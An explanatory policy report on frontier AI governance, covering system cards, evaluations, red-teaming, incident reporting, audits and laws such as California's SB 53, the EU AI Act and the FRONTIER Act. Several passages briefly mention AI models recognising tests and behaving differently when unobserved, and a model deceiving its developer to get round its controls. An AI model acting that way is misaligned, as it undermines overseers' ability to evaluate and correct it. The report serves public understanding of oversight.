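# Which frontier AI governance norms are likely to become routine by 2030, and what decides it

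## What are these norms, and what would it mean for one to scale?

Frontier AI governance norms are practices that governments, researchers and AI companies expect developers to follow when building and releasing the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). Five norms are central: documentation, capability evaluation, red-teaming, monitoring with incident reporting, and third-party audit. Some are little more than company habit, while others are now backed by statute.

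### One model, from training to daily use

Suppose a developer spends several months training a model, lets its own staff use it for a few weeks, and then sells access to the public.

Testing starts before training ends. Engineers save copies of the half-trained model, and the developer's safety staff run capability evaluations on them: structured tests of what the model can do, above all in fields where skill is dangerous. They might check whether it can coach a beginner through laboratory work on a pathogen, or how far it gets into a mock company network. The testers want to find the ceiling. So they give the model tools and expert prompts, train it further for the task, and often work with a version that does not refuse, a set of techniques called elicitation. OpenAI's policy, excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), treats even the result of such an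 effort as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to draw more out of a model after release. (METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models.)

Once the developer has added safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs, a red team attacks the model and its safeguards. The team looks for jailbreaks (prompts that get past the refusals) and for kinds of misuse that nobody thought to write a test for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the key advantage over standardised tests is that a red team can tailor its attacks to the specific system. But results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds they get and which tools the model may use, so a second team may well find different problems.

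Some of these testers are employees, and others work for outside groups, which tend to see the model late. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said the usual notice is 10 to 14 days before public release.

Meanwhile, the developer's own programmers may already be using the model, which is called internal deployment. Monitoring starts at this stage, with software, backed by people, that logs what the model does and raises an alarm when the model accesses systems it shouldn't. After release, monitoring also covers customers' use, where the concern is more often that a person will misuse the model.

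On release day, the developer publishes documentation, mostly as a system card (or model card). The card describes how the developer trained and tested the model, what the tests found, and which limits and risks remain. Outsiders learn about the earlier testing largely through this document, but NPR found that it can give little detail about how the developer reached its results. When it does, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the testing was good.

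Suppose that some weeks later a customer uses the model to break into a hospital's network. An incident report is a notice of a serious failure to an authority or the public. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The hospital break-in might not qualify, because the statute defines these incidents by deaths, injuries, very large losses or a model that deceives its own developer to get round its controls. The definition in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a mainly Chinese writing group, is much wider and includes disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights and property loss. Reporting also requires someone to receive the report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* assessed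 24 countries, with data to the end of August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A third-party audit can happen at any point in this sequence. An auditor is an outside body that uses non-public information to check the developer's claims and practices, such as whether the tests in the system card were run as described and whether the results support the conclusion. Auditors examine the company rather than attacking a system as red-teamers do, but one organisation may do both. For example, METR reported in March 2026 that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several novel vulnerabilities; METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own risk reports. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems for an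 extended period. Anthropic announced the field's first such partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, in mid-September 2026.

### What developers write down in advance

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on what counts as a bad test result and how it will respond. Most are built around if-then commitments, under which the developer applies stated safeguards or stops if a model reaches a stated capability. OpenAI's framework has two capability levels. A model that could amplify existing routes to severe harm counts as "High", and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that could open up new routes to severe harm counts as "Critical", and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place during development too. Across companies, the most common dangers covered are biological weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research.

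METR compared the twelve frameworks in print in December 2025 and picked out nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the capability levels that would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Weight security | To protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To restrict access to dangerous capabilities and prevent their misuse | 12 |
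| Halting deployment | To hold a model back if its safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | To stop building the model in that case | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | To fix when and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updates | To revise the policy over time | 12 |

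Having the element is a low bar. Accountability appears in all twelve frameworks, yet when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the same companies' documents against 65 criteria, the median for risk governance was 20%. The overall median was 18%, and the best framework, Anthropic's, reached 34%. Wording is part of the trouble: a developer that "may consider" a pause has promised very little that an outsider could check. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which is arguably an unfair yardstick for a field this young, and Stelling and colleagues allow that low scores may be natural at this stage. Their comparison among peers is harder to wave away. A company that adopted the best practice already in use on each criterion would score 51%. (Anthropic has rewritten its policy since, so these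 figures describe the end of 2025.)

### How a norm hardens

Most of these norms began as voluntary practices at a few companies, well before anyone could show that they worked. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended starting this early. He argued that mature risk management could take decades, so companies should publish rough commitments early and revise them as they learn, much as they do with products. But voluntary practices aren't binding, and a company can drop one without telling anyone.

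A public pledge gives outsiders a promise they can cite. Seven companies made one at the White House in July 2023. They committed to test models before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on capabilities and limitations, according to the fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Most already ran internal red-teaming, but the agreement by all seven to let outside experts test before release was new, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. The pledge left open who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account, as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted at the time.

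Publishing a framework goes further, because the company must write down thresholds and responses that a reader can later compare with what it does. Sixteen companies promised such documents at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to say at what point a risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it cannot bring below that point.

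A company does not write a code or standard alone. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025.

Law with penalties comes last. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Anthropic welcomed the law, saying that such commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly later", when models are more capable or competition is fiercer.

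Norms don't advance steadily through these steps. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a working group instead. In the reading of Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the sponsor of both bills then relied on transparency and reporting in SB 53 rather than direct mandates on how developers operate. There has been little progress at the federal level. In September 2026, three years after the first White House pledge, six technology companies signed another voluntary pledge, which includes a promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

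### Four measures of scaling

A norm can become more binding on paper without spreading, or lose substance as it spreads, so scaling has to be measured in four separate ways.

Coverage is the share of frontier developers, and of their models, that a norm reaches. For published frameworks, it was twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories in December 2025. A norm such as outside testing can reach a model without its developer taking part. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with "no company involvement".

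Regularity is whether the developer does the work for every release or only for some. This depends heavily on what counts as a new model. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined required a comprehensive assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive such an assessment, which meant roughly a fourfold gain in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic's designated safety officer could also order one. A developer could follow that rule and still release several versions between full assessments. Naver, the Korean internet company, aimed to test every quarter, and sooner if performance rose sixfold.

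Depth is whether the work could have revealed a problem if there had been one. It depends on the testers' time, skill and access to the model, and on how much effort they put into elicitation. Depth is the hardest of the four measures to judge from outside, since a clean result could come from either a safe model or rushed testing.

A norm is durable if developers still follow it when that means giving something up, typically when a check threatens a launch date. A long unbroken record is weak evidence of durability if they were never under pressure to break the norm.

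OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, shows how the measures can diverge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of evaluation before release. It got four and cut the scope of its assessment. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation groups have adopted. Astra would still count in a tally of releases that had an outside biology test. If every developer allowed four days for every model, coverage and regularity would be perfect, but the evaluations would be no deeper than Astra's. Four days may still be enough to catch a glaring danger, and NPR's account doesn't show that SecureBio missed one.

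### Whether a norm is followed, and whether it helps

All four measures describe what developers do. They don't show whether the world is safer as a result, though people often treat the two as the same. An outsider can roughly check compliance by reading documents and counting releases, but showing that a norm reduces risk requires knowing what would have happened without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence on both compliance and risk reduction as thin: one study of earlier voluntary commitments found uneven fulfilment, and there is a lack of evidence on how far mitigations reduce emerging risks in real-world use.

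Evaluation illustrates the gap. A developer can run every test it promised and learn less than it thinks, because models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests and behave differently in them. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. The tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. But even a test that finds a fault reduces risk only if the developer then fixes the fault or delays the release.

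So far, the law mostly concerns compliance. SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to publish a framework, breaching it, or making false statements about it. But the developer chooses the thresholds in the framework, and as the statute is written, a developer could set them too high and still comply in full.

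## What do laws, codes and public pledges now require of frontier developers?

Under California's SB 53, developers set their own thresholds, and New York's law and the leading bill in Congress borrow much of SB 53's structure. European law gives the regulator more say over how developers test and what risk they may accept. Congress had passed no comprehensive law on frontier models by early December 2026, so at the federal level developers are bound mostly by their own promises.

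### The state laws

SB 53 requires more of larger developers, which it defines by revenue. Every developer it covers must publish a transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller developers the report can be short, covering the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Developers above the law's revenue threshold must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must review their published safety framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

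SB 53 does not require a developer to hire an outside evaluator. The developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its report must state the extent of their involvement, so on a plain reading a developer that used none could comply by saying so. Similarly, the developer describes its own testing method, and the statute has no list of tests.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also brought the law close to SB 53 by requiring developers to publish a framework, produce a report for each model and report incidents. Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New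 York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois lawmakers passed Senate Bill 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups the Illinois bill with SB 53 and RAISE as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes".

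Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed AI certifiers and auditors. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could have chosen whether to seek a certificate. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Neither bill's 2025 text required frontier developers to commission an audit, so AB 1405 would matter only once another law did.

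### The EU's Act and its Code

The EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2025, these companies have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

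The Act leaves most of the detail on how to comply to the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. A signatory writes a framework and, normally by the time it releases a model, sends the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why it judges the risks acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

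On outside testing the Code goes well past SB 53. By default, a signatory must have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The Code excuses their absence in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to the risk in question. The developer must have good grounds to consider the reference model's risk acceptable. It must also have found no materially different route to harm, seen no higher scores on quick benchmarks beyond a negligible margin, and know of no difference in design or safeguards that could reasonably raise the risk.
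- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A new flagship model should rarely qualify for the first exemption, since developers build flagships to score higher than their predecessors, but a cheaper or smaller variant often could. The second exemption is more worrying because it depends on how many competent evaluators exist and have time, and the developer doesn't have to delay the release until one is free. The developer first judges whether either exemption applies, though the AI Office can question that judgement afterwards.

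The Code's publication requirements are weaker. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A European regulator may therefore know much more about a model than the public does.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The one-page document has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

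It describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as intended) during training and deployment. This includes monitoring for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the external assessor.

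The Accord's outside check on the controls goes beyond what SB 53 requires. But there is no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will meet regularly to agree standards and best practices, so the companies will help write the standards they are audited against. Basu (2026), in Axios's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The auditor's findings go to the board, and none of the four layers includes a report to the public or the government.

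The Accord may lead to binding rules. Its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". So far, though, the administration has preferred to make requests. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government early access to their models, and the White House had cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed it, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

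### Which norms recur, and which are rare

The table compares the main instruments on the five norms. It leaves out New York's amended law, which follows SB 53 closely, and includes the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

| | California SB 53 (large developers) | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | EU Code, safety chapter | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
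| Status | Binding since January 2026 | Binding since August 2025 | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the Act | Voluntary | Not law |
| Documentation | Public framework; public report with each model | Technical file for regulators; public summary of training data | Framework and model report to the AI Office; public summaries if necessary | Not among its four layers | Public framework; public report with each model |
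| Capability evaluation | By the developer's own published method | State-of-the-art methods | Detailed rules | Monitoring of capabilities | By the developer's published method, above a federal minimum |
| Red-teaming | Not named | Required | Required | Not named | Not named as a duty on developers |
| Incident reporting | To the state | To the AI Office | To the AI Office | Not among its four layers | To the Commerce Department |
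| Outside check | Disclose how far third parties took part | Not required | External evaluators, with two exemptions | External auditor or evaluator | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest |

Some form of capability assessment appears in every column, and documentation and incident reporting appear in all but the Accord. These duties are fairly easy to legislate because a law can require a company to publish its method, or to report a theft of model weights, without defining a good safety test. Audits are harder to legislate. At a Washington panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Industry has an interest in delaying an audit requirement,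 but the concern is legitimate, and the Accord doesn't resolve it.

Most large developers do red-teaming, but SB 53 doesn't name it, and the FRONTIER Act mentions it mainly in the clause that limits what states may require.

Much of the developer's discretion comes from short phrases in these texts. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to review its framework every year and update it "if such developer determines appropriate". The Accord's "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs, since an evaluator may test a model without examining the company. Some of this freedom is sensible, because a developer that had to publish every detail of its biology tests might give readers instructions for making something dangerous. But it also means two companies can follow the same text and do very different amounts of work.

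### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, then sorts developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months.

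The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a transparency report, which the sponsors call a model card, before or when deploying a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses and restrictions, each catastrophic-risk assessment made under the developer's framework, the results, and the extent of any third-party involvement. A knowingly false statement would break the law unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details, but would have to justify the redactions publicly and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

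A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also have to publish a framework and hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it had followed it. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to give the auditor access to the staff, systems and unredacted records that the auditor reasonably needs. It would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

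Combining revenue with spending changes who is covered. A heavily funded lab with few sales could avoid SB 53's heavier duties and still fall into this tier. A company with large sales that spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years could be subject to those duties but fall outside this tier.

A developer with a lax framework could pass such an audit, just as it can comply with SB 53. To address this, the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. This verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and its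 remit would include internal deployment. It could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to act on.

The bill defines "adequate" mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, hoped-for medical advances against a small chance of mass death, and no agreed method exists for doing that. A developer that expects enormous benefits could also use the definition to defend enormous risks. This seems a bigger weakness than anything in the audit clauses, because the whole assessment depends on this definition.

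The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power SB 53 doesn't give California. A suspension could last up to 45 days provisionally, then continue for renewable periods of up to 90 days.

### The fight over state law

In exchange for these duties, Section 9 of the bill would preempt some state laws, meaning that states could not adopt or enforce any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audit and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. California has enforced its duties since January 2026, so it is unclear whether they count as "new", and courts might well have to decide. States would keep their general laws, their rules for businesses that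 use AI, their protections for minors and their control over what state agencies buy.

This is narrower than earlier attempts to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, an executive order from Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state AI laws. Neither the order nor the policy statement is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law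 alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress can preempt state AI laws, and the argument for doing so is partly about consistency. Schruers warned at the December panel that states could define the same AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules would cost small businesses the most. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as AI spreads faster.

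Neither point bears much on frontier safety laws. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which states enacted 131 in 2025, and depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Small businesses don't train models above 10^26 operations. For the handful of companies that do, a second state law modelled on SB 53 probably adds modest work, though that could change if states started requiring different tests or auditors. A better argument for a national rule is that it could go further than the states do by requiring a yearly audit, which SB 53 lacks, setting federal minimum standards and creating a power to stop a dangerous model. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on frontier auditing, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

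AVERI also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The bill as introduced doesn't delay preemption, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year after enactment at the earliest, and the licensed verifiers come later still. For at least a year, a large developer could be free of California's framework rule with no federal one in its place.

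Other defenders of state law object to any preemption because states can act when Congress does not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the December panel that states are "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress examples to build on. SB 53 supports his argument, since the federal bill adopts so much of it. He also told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In June, he and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter against the three-year freeze on state AI laws in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained to the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". H.R. 9925 covers fewer subjects than that draft, but its preemption clause has no end date.

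State bills can also face federal opposition. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it next session.

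### Trahan's revision and the new Congress

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with what she calls floor preemption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect the public more than it does. The full text was not public at the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

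A federal floor would remove the risk that a weak federal law overrides a stronger state one. It would also give industry much less of what it wanted from the bargain, since California could still add duties. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective, which could be hard if, for example, a state law set a shorter reporting deadline for a narrower set of incidents. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested at the December panel that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to settle direct conflicts. That would make the two camps' demands easier to reconcile, if Congress is willing to write a law that strict.

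The midterm elections made a stricter bill more likely to advance. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and take control of both chambers in January 2027. H.R. 9925 had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it lapses with the old Congress, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that calls for independent audits before a developer releases a covered model, as MeriTalk reported. That is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, which isn't tied to any release. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a House seat and wants independently verified safety standards in federal law.

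Any such bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, which Democrats can't reach without about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a federal floor with state laws on top doesn't easily fit that description. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. In the meantime, the state laws stand unless a court blocks them.

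## Is documentation published for every model, and is it informative?

The state laws mostly require developers to publish documents, which the larger ones usually did already. But some important models were released without them. Published documents usually give test results without enough detail to judge them, and very little information about the training data.

### What a system card lets an outsider check

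In the White House pledge of July 2023, companies agreed that a report on a major new model should cover the safety evaluations conducted, significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing (quoted in Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Developers with a safety framework also use the model card to announce which capability thresholds the model has reached and how they have responded.

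OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, as "High" in cybersecurity, a first for the company. In the introduction to the model's card, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet its own framework's standard, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards in question, which guard against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, only for models that could also work alone over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the framework wasn't ambiguous.

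Publishing both this card and the framework let outsiders compare them and spot the mismatch. But OpenAI's defence also depended on how well the model could work alone. OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate that, and readers had no way to check it either.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their flagship models' capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for others to reproduce them. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

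### Risk reports and training-data summaries

A system card describes one model at its release. A periodic risk report, such as those Anthropic publishes, assesses the danger from a developer's models as of a set date, so it can cover internal use and problems that emerged after launch. The developer writes both documents, so neither is an independent assessment.

Anthropic also publishes periodic threat intelligence reports on misuse it has disrupted. The September 2026 edition described a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) uses these reports to argue that companies should first decide who a disclosure is for and what decisions it should inform. A security team can act on a case study like the Mali one, but would learn little from a general statement that the developer takes misuse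 seriously.

The EU's public summary of training data has a different purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its main readers as copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work lawfully. The six-page template asks for general information about the model, its sources of data (public and private datasets, web crawling, users and synthetic data), and how the developer respected copyright limits and removed illegal content. A developer that took data from the web must list the websites that supplied the most, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* explains that the duty to publish a summary extends to open-source models, and that developers who keep training a model after release must update its summary every six months. A complete summary could therefore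 be very useful to a publisher but give a safety researcher almost no information about what the model can do.

### How regularly the documents appear

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025. The model still had no model card on 9 April. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn judged that the 2023 pledge almost certainly covered the model, since Google had promised a report for every major release more powerful than the existing state of the art. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research product weeks after release, and critics said Meta's Llama 4 report was too short and lacked detail.

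The next dispute was about whether Google had released a new model. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

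Gallagher infers that the public had spent that week using an unannounced frontier model. The timing fits, but Google's account doesn't confirm it, and the longer reasoning may explain some of the jump in the score. Even by its own account, though, Google had run additional evaluations and pointed outsiders to the old ones. A rule that requires a card for every "new model" can allow this, because the developer initially decides what counts as new.

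Since August 2025, the EU has required developers to publish training-data summaries for new models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only four by 20 January 2026, all from smaller developers such as Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, and none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), however, Blankvoort and colleagues suspected the reason was that the Commission couldn't enforce the duty until August 2026.

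The August count by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, supports them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) came out five days after enforcement began, and by then OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral had all published summaries. The template had been public since July 2025 and much smaller teams had already completed it, though some of these companies may have needed the time to prepare. Later in August, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

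By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing. The number of summaries had doubled, but the share of listed models without one had barely changed, at a little over a third. These shares are rough, because one summary can cover several models and some concern older models that have until August 2027. "Missing" is also the lab's own preliminary judgement. Its missing list includes Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though the lab accepts that Sol might not need a separate summary if OpenAI built it on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

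### How informative they are

The lab grades each summary with 242 questions, such as whether the developer has given its name and, separately, a contact address. Each answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if not, and the score is weighted by importance. The assessors average the results for each part of the template, leaving out questions that don't apply, and convert the totals into two letter grades. The grades are for transparency, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and usefulness, which covers how easily readers can find and understand the document.

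In August, the average grade was mostly C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. In the December list, no graded model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, got C+ and D+. The summary for the original Swiss Apertus models got A and A+, and the summary for Apertus v1.5 got B+ and A+.

A mediocre grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law, because the method counts the template's optional sections as mandatory. The assessors had only the documents, not the training data, so a high grade doesn't show that a summary is true. The template is also easier for some developers to complete. Bria AI, for example, said it trained only on licensed data, and the template has relatively little to fill in about such data.

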